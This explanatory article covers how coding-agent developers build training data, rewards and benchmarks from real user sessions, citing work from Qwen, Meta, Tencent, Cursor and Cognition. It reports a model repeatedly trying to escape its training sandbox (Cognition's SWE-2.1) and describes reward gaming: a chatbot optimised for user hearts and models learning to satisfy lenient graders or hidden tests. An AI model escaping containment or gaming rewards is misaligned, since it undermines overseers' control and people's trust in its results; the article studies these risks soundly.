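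The training mix should still include small edits, because without easy tasks a model might learn to treat every request as a large project. Agents can make small edits correctly but too slowly, and Cursor penalises rollouts for length, with a larger penalty per extra step on short tasks than on long ones. The team should also keep checking that performance on common tasks doesn't fall.

The damage from a failure also matters, and usage counts don't measure it. A botched small edit might waste a minute of an engineer's time, while a botched migration could delete customer records. If the team judged a failed migration to be ten times as harmful as any other failure, migrations would account for 68% of the total harm and dominate the training. That factor of ten is a guess, so capping the share of any one category would be safer than following the formula exactly.

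Cursor designed the training tasks for Composer 2 to reflect "the most common use cases" and published a breakdown by category. Its report doesn't explain how it measured use, so the figures could come from session counts, staff judgment or something else. The shares also didn't stay fixed. Later in training, Cursor sampled harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns and the amount of reasoning in the rollouts. It published no comparison showing how much this change helped.

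Usage also depends on what the current agent can do. People stop asking for things that fail, and start asking for more when a better model arrives. As agents improved, Cursor's developers increasingly had them run long commands, monitor experiments and analyse data. A training mix based on last year's sessions would include too little of this work, so the team has to measure usage again after each major release and include some tasks that few people attempt yet.

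### What the counts leave out

Labelling errors matter most for rare tasks. If the model mislabelled 1% of the other sessions as migrations, about a sixth of the sessions labelled as migrations would be something else. Before building environments for a rare category, a team could ask users who have agreed to human review whether staff may check a small sample of their sessions.

Minimum group sizes can also hide rare tasks. With a minimum of 50 conversations, a task that occurs 40 times in a sample of 100,000 is left out. A larger sample can include it if enough different users do it. But Clio's privacy rules also cover information that could identify a specific organisation, so a group about one company's in-house deployment tool shouldn't appear at any sample size. Clio's ban on proper nouns may remove the names of libraries and databases too, which a team needs to install the right software.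 Factory keeps some of this information by recording programming languages and frameworks as separate attributes.

A label such as "fix errors in payment code" comes with no codebase, bug or test, so an agent can't attempt it. The team has to write a suitable task, find one in open-source code, or build one from sessions it has permission to use. A task with the right label can still be much too easy, since real jobs often need far larger changes than open-source benchmark problems. To avoid this, the team could also collect the typical number of files and lines changed for each group, and look for tasks of a similar size.

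## Reading success and failure from users' corrections

Usage counts show a team which tasks to build, but not whether its agent handled a particular session well. A benchmark checks that with a test suite, but the shop's tests in the payment-retry example presumably passed while the bug was live, so passing them again is weak evidence that the bug is fixed. The engineer's behaviour is better evidence. She rejected the first fix, made no complaint about the second, renamed a variable and committed the result. A team can turn behaviour like this into labels for the agent's responses and train on the labels.

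### What each signal can mean

| What the user does | What it usually suggests | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agent's edit | The code works | Nobody checked it, or the user plans to replace it later |
| Reverts an edit | The edit was wrong | The user changed plans, or undid good changes along with a bad one |
| Complains or corrects | The agent failed | The user's own machine caused the error, or the user has an unusual preference |
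| Rewrites the agent's code | The code was wrong or incomplete | The user prefers other names, or has moved on to the next feature |
| Praises the result | The work was good | The user missed a bug |
| Moves on without comment | The user is satisfied | The user gave up, or hasn't noticed the failure |

Users' silence is the hardest of these signals to interpret. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that 79% of the failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the answers with ones from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but most were still invisible. Programmers may notice more failures, since broken code tends to crash. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users of AI, compared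 with 22.1% among highly fluent ones. A team that learned only from complaints would miss most of the failures that beginners run into.

Whether users keep an agent's code is also an ambiguous sign of success. *SWE-chat* measures how much they keep with a logging tool that developers opted in to, which links each session to the resulting commit and records which lines the agent wrote. The collection has grown to almost 18,000 sessions, and 59.4% of the code that agents produced in them survived into a commit. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 55.9% where people and agents wrote it together. But an automatic scanner also found about three times as many security flaws per line introduced by the mostly agent-written commits. Users probably kept more of that code partly because they checked it less.

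Complaints are clearer, but many apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan, that doesn't make the first answer wrong for other people. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model sorted real criticisms from chat logs and classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to all users who ask the same question. A reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the model's decisions in a sample.

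### Whether criticism helps a model improve

Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is for training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model write new answers to replace those that users had criticised, either with the criticism in view or from scratch. Using the criticism helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex ones. Praise was even less reliable. In one of their two datasets, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get harmful answers, and users praised the model for complying.

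Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that criticism is useful and that automatic judges hide its value. They planted errors in good answers, such as leaving out the condition that limits what a database command deletes, and asked two models to improve the answers. The smaller model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it. The larger one fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. On real criticisms from chat logs, feedback raised the smaller model's rate from 26% to 53% and the larger one's from 70% to 89%.

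They then took the real cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which of the two answers was better. It chose the corrected answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A researcher who relied on that judge would conclude that feedback does little or even hurts. The evidence from real chats is weaker than it looks, though, because the automatic check for whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 on the planted errors. The planted-error results make a good case that criticism contains usable information, especially for a weaker model, but that criticism was written by a model that knew what the error was.

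### How the Qwen team labelled 125,528 sessions

Alibaba's language model team, Qwen, trained on coding feedback at a much larger scale in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The sessions came from the company's senior software engineers, who used a coding assistant in their daily work. Such users give specific, technically informed complaints, but they aren't typical customers.

The team had Qwen-Plus, one of its own models, label each session round by round, where a round is one user message and the agent's complete response to it. Each message after the opening request is treated as feedback on the previous response. The dataset has 535,737 rounds. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users rarely praise an agent that does its job, and usually just ask for the next thing.

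The most important rule is that the label records only what the user expressed. If a user rejects a correct answer, the label is negative, and a separate fairness field marks the complaint as unreasonable. If a user approves code with an obvious bug, the label is positive, but the same field marks the response as unsuitable for use as a good example. The model should label an ambiguous message neutral, and a message that mixes praise and criticism of the agent's work negative.

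Other rules cover messages that are easy to mislabel. "Okay" is positive if the user then uses the result, but neutral if a new task follows, because the word may only mark a change of subject. An error message is negative if it came from running the agent's code, but neutral if the agent had asked to see it. "Did you forget to add the index?" is negative even though it is a question. If the user never specified a login method and then asks to change the one the agent chose, the label is neutral, because the agent broke no instruction. If the user supplies corrected code, the label is negative.

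Each negative label also gets one of six reasons. Execution errors, where the agent understood the request but implemented it badly, made up 56.6%, and misunderstandings made up 21.1%. The rest were omissions, unrequested changes, inefficiency and poor communication. These shares depend partly on the scheme, which ranks execution errors first when several reasons apply and has no category for ignoring an explicit instruction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has such a category, and it was the most common problem in the 20,574 public coding sessions analyzed, at 38.33% of episodes. A team that relied on the Qwen breakdown alone might train too little on following instructions.

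The labels could also be wrong. The Qwen team reports that 98.9% of users' verdicts were reasonable, and that 60.8% of rounds were negative in failed sessions compared with 7.6% in successful ones. But the same model produced all these labels, and it saw only summaries of the agent's tool calls, which made it hard to check whether a complaint was fair. The team doesn't report how often its labels match human ones. Tang and colleagues found that a single pass by a strong model, GPT-5.4, was unreliable. It often flagged behaviour based on its own opinion when the developer hadn't objected. A second pass kept only 53.9% of the episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the kept episodes correct. The Qwen rule against mixing in the labeller's own opinion addresses the same mistake, but adding a second pass would be sensible.

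The measured rate of negative feedback also depends on how it is defined. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back on or interrupted the agent in 50.2% of prompts, two and a half times the Qwen team's negative rate. The users and agents were different, but the Qwen team's preference for neutral labels probably explains part of the gap.

### Training on the labels

The simplest way to train on these sessions is supervised fine-tuning, which makes every response in the data more likely, good or bad. The Qwen team used this as its baseline, then tried giving each token a weight according to its label:

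loss = −average of [w(label) × log π(token)]

Here π(token) is the probability that the model gives to the token, given everything before it. The weight w was 1.2 for positive text, 1.0 for neutral and 0.8 for negative. A weight of 0.8 still trains the model to make a rejected response more likely, but less strongly.

When the team set the negative weight to zero, the average score on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. A weight of 0.5 gave 35.1%, and only 0.8 beat the baseline, with 44.4%. Dropping whole sessions that had failed or that the user had abandoned brought no significant gain.

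The team's explanation is that rejected responses still contain much worth learning. In the payment retry, the agent's first response ended in the wrong edit, but before that it queried the payments service and found the evidence for the bug, three requests with the same key. Discarding the response would remove that good work along with the mistake. Users may also complain more about hard tasks, in which case discarding negative responses would leave mostly easy ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Oddly, a weight of 0.5 did worse than zero, which suggests that some of the differences are noise.

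Reweighting can't teach a model to avoid a response. For that, the team used a second method, which it calls Span-KTO. It builds on KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each example rather than pairs of better and worse answers. A span here is the agent's whole response to one user message. For each labelled span, the method first measures how much more likely the response has become since training began:

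r = sum over the span's tokens of [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)]

π_ref is the model as it was before this training. The method then subtracts a reference point z, a running average of r over recent spans, to get a = r − z. The loss is:

- for a positive span, −λ₊ × σ(β × a)
- for a negative span, −λ₋ × σ(−β × a)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the labels affect training, and the two λ values weight the positive and negative spans. Neutral text gets the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which the method adds to the average loss on the labelled spans.

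Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has become about 5% more likely per token, so that r is about 50, and z is 10. Then a is 40. With the team's best setting, β = 0.01, and both λ values at 1, σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the loss is −0.60 if the user liked the response and −0.40 if the user rejected it. Training lowers the loss by making liked responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Once a rejected response reaches a = −500, its loss is −0.993, close to the minimum of −1, so making it even less likely barely lowers the loss. This limits the damage to any useful steps inside a rejected response.

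Span-KTO scored higher than both other methods on all five of the team's benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench checked by human reviewers, it solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for the baseline. On Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, it scored 28.1% and the baseline 14.8%. Familiarity with the company's code can't be the only reason for that gain, because the baseline had trained on the same sessions. On an instruction-following benchmark, reweighting scored 67.0%, close to Span-KTO's 67.4% and above the baseline's 62.3%. The team also had a model rate the agents' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified. On failed tasks, the efficiency rating rose by 34.5% and the communication rating by 26.5%.

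The developer tested its own models and reported the best checkpoint of each method. It also seems to have chosen β using the same benchmarks it reported. Still, the worst of the three values it tried averaged 43.8% on the SWE-bench tests, compared with 41.8% for the baseline. The best value averaged 47.8% when training was allowed two passes through the data, but 42.2% with one. More importantly, all the benchmarks use set tasks, and the developer didn't report whether engineers corrected the new model less often, which was the aim of the training.

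The method's biggest weakness is that it trains the model to imitate the responses that came before neutral messages, which make up about three-quarters of the data. If many users miss failures, as they did in Potts and Sudhof's chats, the model will learn to repeat those failures. Senior engineers probably miss fewer failures than beginners, so the method might work less well on beginners' sessions.

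Meta instead trained a separate reward model to predict how users would react to its chatbot's messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a message, which only about 0.1% of messages receive. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. The researchers then added the predicted hearts to the training reward and compared three versions in a randomised test on live users, with at least a million prompts each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the new reward and by 28% with a larger one, the latter from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

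Scores from Meta's helpfulness reward model meanwhile dropped by 4% and 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful, and it began to say "bye" too often because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. The Qwen team had decided against a reward model because it expected a stronger agent to exploit the gap between the predicted verdict and what the user really wanted. Meta's result supports that concern, which also applies when companies use live feedback directly as a reward. Training directly on labelled sessions avoids the reward model's prediction errors, but a model can still learn to please users in ways that don't help them.

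### Taking the user's final code as the answer

A complaint shows that a response was wrong, and a user's correction often also shows what the right response would have been. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such corrections at Tencent to train a code-completion model, which suggests code at the cursor as a developer types. This model is much simpler than an agent because it produces one piece of text and calls no tools.

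Every time the tool asks the model for a suggestion, Echo saves the code before and after the cursor as two fixed anchors. It then tracks how the text between them changes, whether the developer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. Tracking stops when the developer moves to another file or changes one of the anchors. The text between the anchors at that point becomes the target, the code that the model should have suggested.

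The raw target is often too long, because the developer may have written several more lines before leaving. A larger language model cuts it down to the next logical unit, such as one line or one function call, with instructions not to change its logic. Another model then removes examples that contain syntax errors, passwords or personal data, and those where the context and the target disagree about whether the completion model should suggest anything. Examples with an empty target teach the completion model when to suggest nothing, but they can also make it suggest too little. With 50,000 examples, the best mix was one empty target for every ten with code. The team also used fewer trivial completions, such as closing brackets, and fewer edits that looked like large pasted blocks.

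These 50,000 examples equal less than 2% of the product's requests in one day, when more than 10,000 users at Tencent Cloud made an average of 273 requests each. The team trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on the examples by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The paper shows this as a monthly curve that starts with the earlier model and rises as the team improved its pipeline. It mentions A/B tests in connection with choosing the data mix but doesn't describe a randomised comparison behind the main result, so changes in the product, its users or their projects could account for some of the increase. For users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, with gains in every programming language reported. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned the habits of Tencent's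 staff, but the paper doesn't state whether these users were randomly assigned either.

Dong and colleagues overstate their case when they call their production measures "un-gamifiable", because a tool can raise its acceptance rate by making only safe, obvious suggestions. Their second measure, the share of all code that came from the tool, helps rule this out. It rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the tool wasn't merely suggesting less. But that is a relative gain of about 9%, compared with 39% for acceptance, so the main change was probably that developers had fewer bad suggestions to reject.

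### Labelling the payment retry by both methods

Under the Qwen rules, the engineer's opening message, "payment retry keeps failing, pls fix", is neutral because it is the task description. Her second message, "no, the delay is fine, it's the key, look at the charge client", is negative with high confidence. The reason is probably misunderstanding, since the agent went in the wrong direction. The complaint is fair. Span-KTO would make the agent's whole first response less likely, including the useful query to the payments service.

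The second response contains the correct fix but gets no positive label, because the engineer renamed a variable and committed the code without replying. Presumably the method would treat the response as neutral and train the model to imitate it. The labeller can also pair a rejected response with its accepted correction, which is especially useful for training, but only if the user confirms the correction before the session ends. The Qwen team found only 9,253 such pairs. It could have found more by counting a commit as acceptance.

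Echo handles only code completion, so suppose the engineer had fixed the bug by hand with a completion tool. She puts the cursor in the charge client, between the line that starts a retry and the line that sends the charge. The tool suggests a longer wait. She deletes that and writes a line that creates a new key after a refusal. When she opens another file, Echo takes her line as the target, including the variable name she chose. If the same name also appeared in the anchor code, however, renaming it there would end the tracking, possibly before she had finished.

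Echo's example contains the right answer but nothing about how to find it. An agent trained to go straight from "payment retry keeps failing" to a new key might learn to guess the cause instead of checking the payments service. The Qwen example includes the investigation, but training on it penalises the steps that found the evidence along with the mistake that followed. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that for agents the target would have to be a verified sequence of actions rather than a piece of code, and they leave that to future work.

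### When the final code is a workaround

Both methods rely on users recognising a good result and having time to insist on it. Suppose that the shop is losing sales on a Friday evening, and the engineer removes the key from retried charges. Payments go through again, but some customers could now pay twice because the service can no longer recognise repeats. She commits the code and plans to fix it on Monday. Echo would treat this code as the ideal answer, since it contains none of the broken syntax, secrets or malicious patterns that Echo checks for. If she had told the agent "works, thanks", the Qwen rules would label the response positive, and only the fairness field might catch the problem.

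Dong and colleagues accept this objection and expect it to matter more as models improve. A weak model can learn a lot even from hurried corrections, but a strong one may already write better code than a tired engineer will settle for. They propose an automatic system to judge the quality of the final code, but haven't built it.

An easier safeguard would be to wait and see whether the code lasts. If the engineer replaces the Friday code on Monday, the team could drop the first version or use the second as the target. Echo follows an edit for minutes or hours, but over several weeks it gets hard to tell which later change corrected which suggestion. A team could test the idea on public data such as *SWE-chat*, which links sessions to commits, and *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions that also draws on donated collections such as DataClaw. But temporary fixes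 can stay in a codebase for years, so survival isn't proof of quality. For code that handles money or personal data, the team should also require evidence that doesn't depend on whether the user corrects the code, such as a test that fails if a customer pays twice.

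## Turning sessions into tasks that can be run and graded

A team can use users' corrections to label how well a recorded attempt went. Reinforcement learning needs new attempts, so the team has to recreate the situation in which the user asked for help. This requires a request, a copy of the codebase and its environment, and a verifier to score what the agent does. The team can use the resulting task for training or as a benchmark question, but not both, because training on a question inflates the model's score on it.

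In *ProdCodeBench*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) at Meta describe in detail how they turned developers' sessions with a coding assistant into a benchmark. They started with tens of thousands of committed changes and kept a few hundred at most.

### Choosing sessions and rebuilding the starting point

The team first looks for sessions with a known outcome, usually a change that the user committed. Meta's code editor records every keystroke and logs which of the assistant's suggestions remain in the commit, so the researchers could match a request to a change that Meta had approved and merged. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes a similar feature, Cursor Blame, which traces committed code back to the request that produced it.

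Jha and colleagues kept only sessions with a single message from the developer, and dropped any change that came out of more than one session. That message then plausibly covers the whole change, and nobody has to simulate the developer's replies. But this also discards every session in which the developer corrected the agent, and those are probably the most useful to learn from.

For a small project, restoring the codebase can be as simple as checking out the commit before the change and installing the library versions from that date. This often fails at Meta, which keeps the code for many projects in one huge repository. Its command-line tools and compilers expire after 30 to 365 days, its search tools index the latest code, and its build system relies on indexes that last for days or weeks. Meta's researchers instead took the current repository and reversed the change that had solved the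 problem. They discarded the task if later changes conflicted with the reversal. Tasks become outdated as the code changes, so Meta keeps replacing them. The new tasks are more recent than the models' training data, but scores from different months aren't directly comparable.

Neither method recovers edits the developer hadn't committed when asking for help. Jha and colleagues plan to store workspace snapshots to fill this gap.

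The request should stay as the user typed it. Meta's developers write "GK" for "gatekeeper", the internal name of a switch that turns a feature on or off, and refer to earlier changes by number. Rewriting such requests in clear English would make the tasks easier. The researchers deleted automated messages, such as requests to summarise a conversation, because no developer had written them. They also used a model to remove requests whose results tests can't easily check, such as changes to documentation or to a page's appearance. The model agreed with two human reviewers on 29 of 30 sampled requests. In the other, a developer seemed to be asking whether a change in behaviour was intentional, but the model classified the message as a request for a bug fix.

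### Writing the tests and checking them

Meta's verifier uses only automated tests. A fail-to-pass test fails on the code before the user's change and passes after it. A pass-to-pass test passes on both versions and catches changes that break working code. About a quarter of the original ProdCodeBench tasks had only pass-to-pass tests. An agent that did nothing would pass those tasks, and the researchers compared models only on the others.

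Running every test in Meta's repository for every change would be impractical, so a search tool suggests tests that the change may affect, and an agent reads the code to confirm the connection. Human reviewers agreed with the agent on 12 of 15 pairs of changes and tests, but with so few pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. The researchers then ran the confirmed tests several times on both versions of the code and set aside any with inconsistent results.

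Running a test once on each version of the code isn't enough to show that it is a fail-to-pass test. Suppose a test passes at random half the time, whatever the code does. It has a 25% chance of failing before the change and passing after it, as a real fail-to-pass test would. With three runs on each version, the chance of three failures followed by three passes is 1 in 64, so about 16 of 1,000 such tests would be wrongly accepted instead of 250. Tests that fail only occasionally are harder to catch. One that fails in a tenth of runs has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row, and a 12% chance of passing 20 times. If it were used in training, it would mark one correct attempt in ten as a failure.

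As a final check, Jha and colleagues ran an agent that made no edits, and it scored 0%. A team should also confirm that the user's own change scores 100%.

### Removing the answer

An agent can sometimes look up the fix instead of working it out. Jha and colleagues removed requests that mentioned the change that had resolved them, because the agent could retrieve that change by its number. They also found that one of the agent's tools, which shows the edits in the current workspace, could reveal the reversal of the developer's change, and the agent could work out the solution from that. Commit history, review comments and stored transcripts also need to be checked for leaks.

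A model can also have learned the answer in training. About 65% of the changes kept in ProdCodeBench consisted entirely of AI suggestions that the developer had accepted unmodified. As Jha and colleagues acknowledge, a model from the same family as the one that wrote the suggestions may only be reproducing that earlier solution when it attempts the task. For the same reason, a team that has trained on labelled sessions, as the Qwen team did, has to keep those sessions out of its benchmark.

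### The payment retry as a task

Meta's single-message rule would reject the payment-retry session because the engineer had to correct the agent. A less strict team could keep the session and use only her opening message, "payment retry keeps failing, pls fix", as the prompt, because her correction pointed to the key, which the agent could have identified from the payments service's response. If she had later asked for something new, the opening message would no longer describe everything the final code does, and the team would have to drop the session or include her later message.

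The team restores the codebase from before the session and supplies the service's recorded response. The shop's tests passed while the bug was live, so the team writes a new one. It builds a small fake payments service that repeats its first response whenever it receives the same key. The test makes the service refuse a charge once and then checks that a retry succeeds. The old code fails because its retry reuses the key and gets the stored refusal back, and the engineer's fix passes.

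The Friday-evening workaround, which removes the key, also passes. The team therefore adds a pass-to-pass test in which the service accepts a charge but its reply gets lost. The code tries again, and the customer must pay only once. The old code passes because it reuses the key, and the engineer's fix passes because it creates a new key only after a refusal. The workaround fails because it charges the customer twice.

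Both tests check only what reaches the service and what the customer pays. They don't depend on the variable that the engineer renamed, so an agent can still pass if it fixes the bug in a different part of the code.

The table shows how many sessions might survive each step for an invented coding agent.

| Requirement | Share that passes | Sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| The team has permission and has removed private data | | 100,000 |
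| The user committed a change from the session | 40% | 40,000 |
| The request covers the whole change | 50% | 20,000 |
| The codebase can run again | 60% | 12,000 |
| A test could check the result | 50% | 6,000 |
| At least one test fails before and passes after | 30% | 1,800 |
| The tests give the same result every time | 90% | 1,620 |
| The agent can't find the answer | 90% | 1,458 |
| The tests accept other correct solutions | 70% | 1,020 |

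The final yield of about 1% is the same order of magnitude as Meta's. Missing tests cause the largest loss that the team could reduce. Writing enough tests to double the 1,800 would yield about 2,040 tasks, assuming the new tests were as good as the old ones.

Filtering also changes the mix of tasks. According to a revised version of Meta's paper, which renames the benchmark Harvest, the filter for relevant tests kept about 60% of tasks that delete unused code but about 84% of feature requests. The pipeline also drops vague requests and sessions that never led to a commit. A team that planned its training mix from usage counts would have to reweight it after filtering.

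Jha and colleagues consider a few hundred tasks too few for reinforcement learning, which they say typically needs tens of thousands of scored attempts. Repeating tasks would supply more attempts, but Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice. If 1% of sessions yielded a task, 20,000 tasks would require two million sessions with permission. Most teams will therefore need other sources of training tasks, even if their sessions provide a good benchmark.

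The first version of Meta's paper reported solve rates from 53.2% to 72.2% for four models, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest. The revised version reports 42.9% to 58.2% for five models. Meta hasn't released the tasks, so outsiders can't repeat either test.

### CursorBench

Cursor built its internal benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. Its requests are much shorter than those in public benchmarks, and the changes are much larger.

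In the task where a job reports failure even though a retry succeeded, the retry loop contains `using`, a keyword that makes the program clean up a resource automatically when it has finished with it. The build tool esbuild 0.20.2 translates `using` into older JavaScript that stores any error in a variable. The translated code doesn't clear this variable between attempts, so if the first attempt fails and a later one succeeds, the clean-up step raises the first error again.

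An agent that looks for a mistake in the engineer's logic won't find this bug. The task also depends on the build tool's version, because the bug could disappear if the team rebuilt the environment with a newer one. Several fixes could be correct, such as upgrading the tool, moving the loop body into its own function, or avoiding the keyword.

Another task starts with a display bug in which a chat response repeats itself in ever longer fragments. The engineer points to 954 stored responses and wants to know how common the bug is. The agent has to write a detector and report the exact number of affected responses. That number is easy to grade, but the request doesn't define the bug precisely. Some responses show only two growing fragments before settling into a repeated line, and an agent could have a defensible reason to exclude these and still fail.

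Other requests are even shorter. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, describes one that consists of an error report and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong module, to test whether the agent checks the claim.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, 25.3 points above its base model, Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, in the same harness, it gained only 8.6 points. Cursor's training may have improved skills that the public benchmark doesn't measure. The training tasks may also resemble CursorBench, since Cursor chose both. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, adds that Cursor uses CursorBench throughout training, which makes it easy to choose settings that suit the benchmark. However, GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% without Cursor's training, so a model can do well without that advantage.

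CursorBench scores also depend heavily on the version. GPT-5.6 Sol at its low reasoning setting scored 52.6% on version 3.2 and 24.6% on version 4.0, to which Cursor added longer tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also publishes CursorBench results, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard.

### What one company's staff leave out

Both tasks that Cursor published in its report come from software for running language models, a large part of what Cursor makes. Its engineers can also name the right file and attach the right logs. A customer who maintains a hospital's billing system may have neither the vocabulary nor the logs, and an agent trained only on Cursor's requests might be worse at asking for the missing information. Meta's tasks have similar limits, because they come from one assistant and one company's codebase.

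This narrowness is useful when a company is choosing a model for its own staff, but it is a problem when other people treat the score as a general ranking, or when a developer trains a model for everyone on tasks from one office. Cursor could broaden the set by adding tasks from customers who allow training, although those would come mostly from personal plans.

Private code doesn't guarantee that a benchmark stays secret, either. Cursor discloses that an earlier snapshot of its codebase accidentally entered the training data of xAI's Grok 4.5. Cursor marks the model's scores with an asterisk and says the size of the advantage is unclear.

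### When several answers are correct

Short requests leave many decisions to the agent, so a test written around one solution can reject another that works. Jain argues that public benchmarks either penalise such alternatives or add artificial requirements to rule them out. He cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified problems that models kept failing, which found flawed tests in nearly 60% of them. Weak tests can also accept wrong code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, cites an audit of 30 leading SWE-bench agents in which about one in five "solved" patches was wrong.

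In training, a wrongly rejected solution counts as a failure. Suppose four rollouts attempt the payment retry. Two fix the charge client as the engineer did, one fixes the bug elsewhere, and one changes the delay, which doesn't fix the bug. If the tests call a function that exists only in the engineer's version, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the valid fix made elsewhere gets a weight of −0.5, the same as the change to the delay. Over many tasks, the model would learn to guess what the hidden tests require.

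A benchmark's overall score can hide these errors. If engineers judge 100 of 200 attempts correct, and the tests accept 70 of the correct attempts and 20 of the wrong ones, the measured success rate is 45%, close to the true 50%. Yet the tests gave the wrong verdict on 50 attempts, or 25%. Such tests might be adequate for a rough comparison of models, but they would provide a poor reward for training.

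Meta avoids much of the problem by dropping vague requests, but it then measures mostly the tidier part of real work. Adding the missing details to the request also makes the tests fairer, but it gives the agent help that users don't provide, and the RealSWE experiments showed that it makes bug fixes easier.

The other approach is to keep the request short and use a more flexible verifier. Cursor uses what Jain calls "agentic graders", models that act as agents while they grade. He describes them as reliable but gives no error rate, and Cursor later changed the grading criteria for some editing tasks, which suggests the original criteria had faults. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark whose task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. The benchmark gives the agent the project's own guidelines on tests and style, as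 a human contributor would have, and raises the difficulty through rubrics for code quality. The guidelines narrow the range of acceptable answers without revealing the solution.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) combine formal checks, where these exist, with model-written reviews of everything the agent did. Their company, Explyt, uses the system every night to look for faults in its own agent. Each review explains the score, so an engineer can spot a bad verdict, but nobody could read the explanations for every attempt in a large training run.

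These sources largely do not measure how accurately models grade work on real coding requests. In chat-log experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, an automatic check agreed poorly with human reviewers, which is a reason for caution. Jha and colleagues scored results without model judges but relied on models to select the tasks and tests.

A team could combine the two by sending only the attempts that fail the tests to a model judge. In the example of 200 attempts, the tests reject 30 correct attempts and 80 wrong ones. If the judge accepted 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, 24 more correct attempts and 8 more wrong ones would pass. Wrong verdicts would fall from 50 to 34, but the number of wrong attempts earning a reward would rise from 20 to 28. The team would have to keep checking samples by hand, because a model in training can learn to produce more of the wrong attempts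 that the judge accepts. Cursor did a check by hand when Claude Fable 5 scored suspiciously well on CursorBench. Its staff read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks to see whether it had cheated, and concluded that it had solved them.

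## Training inside the product's own harness and tools

A task built from a session supplies the request, the codebase and the tests, but the agent still needs a harness. Researchers often use a small general one, sometimes with a command line as its only tool. A company that sells an agent can instead train the model in the harness its customers use, so that the model practises with the same tools, prompts and error messages. This requires running a second copy of much of the product at the scale of training. Cursor's March 2026 account of Composer 2 describes this process in unusual detail, though most of the evidence that the approach works also comes from Cursor.

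### How Cursor reproduces its product

Each rollout begins with a codebase on its own virtual machine, where Cursor installs a shared library of tools that the harness calls remotely. Tools that read files or run commands need nothing outside the machine, but semantic search, which finds code by meaning rather than exact words, depends on other services. Cursor therefore runs a shadow copy of its production backend (the servers behind the editor) and uses it to prepare datasets and serve rollouts. Because the copy runs the production code, Cursor doesn't have to write an imitation of each tool and keep it up to date. In the payment-retry task, a search for "code that retries a charge" should return results in the same format that the engineer's agent received.

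The virtual machines run on Anyrun, Cursor's platform for untrusted code, which also runs the cloud agents Cursor sells. Each machine can run a browser and a graphical desktop. Reinforcement learning launches rollouts in bursts, so the platform has to start machines quickly. One Anyrun cluster can schedule more than 500 machines per second, or 100,000 in a little over three minutes.

Anyrun can also take a snapshot of a machine, including its files and memory, or fork it into a second running copy. If hardware fails after an agent has made 200 tool calls, Cursor can rebuild the machine from a snapshot and hand it to the verifier instead of rerunning the whole rollout. Engineers can keep the final state and inspect it later, for example when an agent earns a suspiciously high reward.

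All internet traffic from a machine goes through a proxy called Anygress, which applies rules to each request and removes sensitive headers. Cursor redirects connections to the proxy instead of using environment variables, the common method, because some programs ignore those variables and an agent that lists them can see that it isn't on an ordinary laptop. Cursor also installs a certificate when the machine starts, so that programs accept the proxy as the site they wanted. In the payment-retry task, such a proxy could stop the agent from charging a real card. It couldn't supply a payments service that declines the card in the right way, so matching the harness doesn't close that part of the gap between training and real use.

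Realistic machines also need strong isolation, because the agent can run any program on them. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tested its sandbox throughout the training of its newest model. The model tried to break out, and a successful escape alerted researchers. Staff had already attacked the setup to find its weaknesses, but the model found new ones four times. SWE-2.1 trained partly on hacking tasks, so it was probably better at this than most coding models.

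Cursor tests checkpoints during training by running a pinned version of its backend and editor for each evaluation job. Without pinning, a later checkpoint could score higher because the model improved or because the product changed. The same setup lets Cursor test a new system prompt while holding the model fixed.

### Where training differs from the product on purpose

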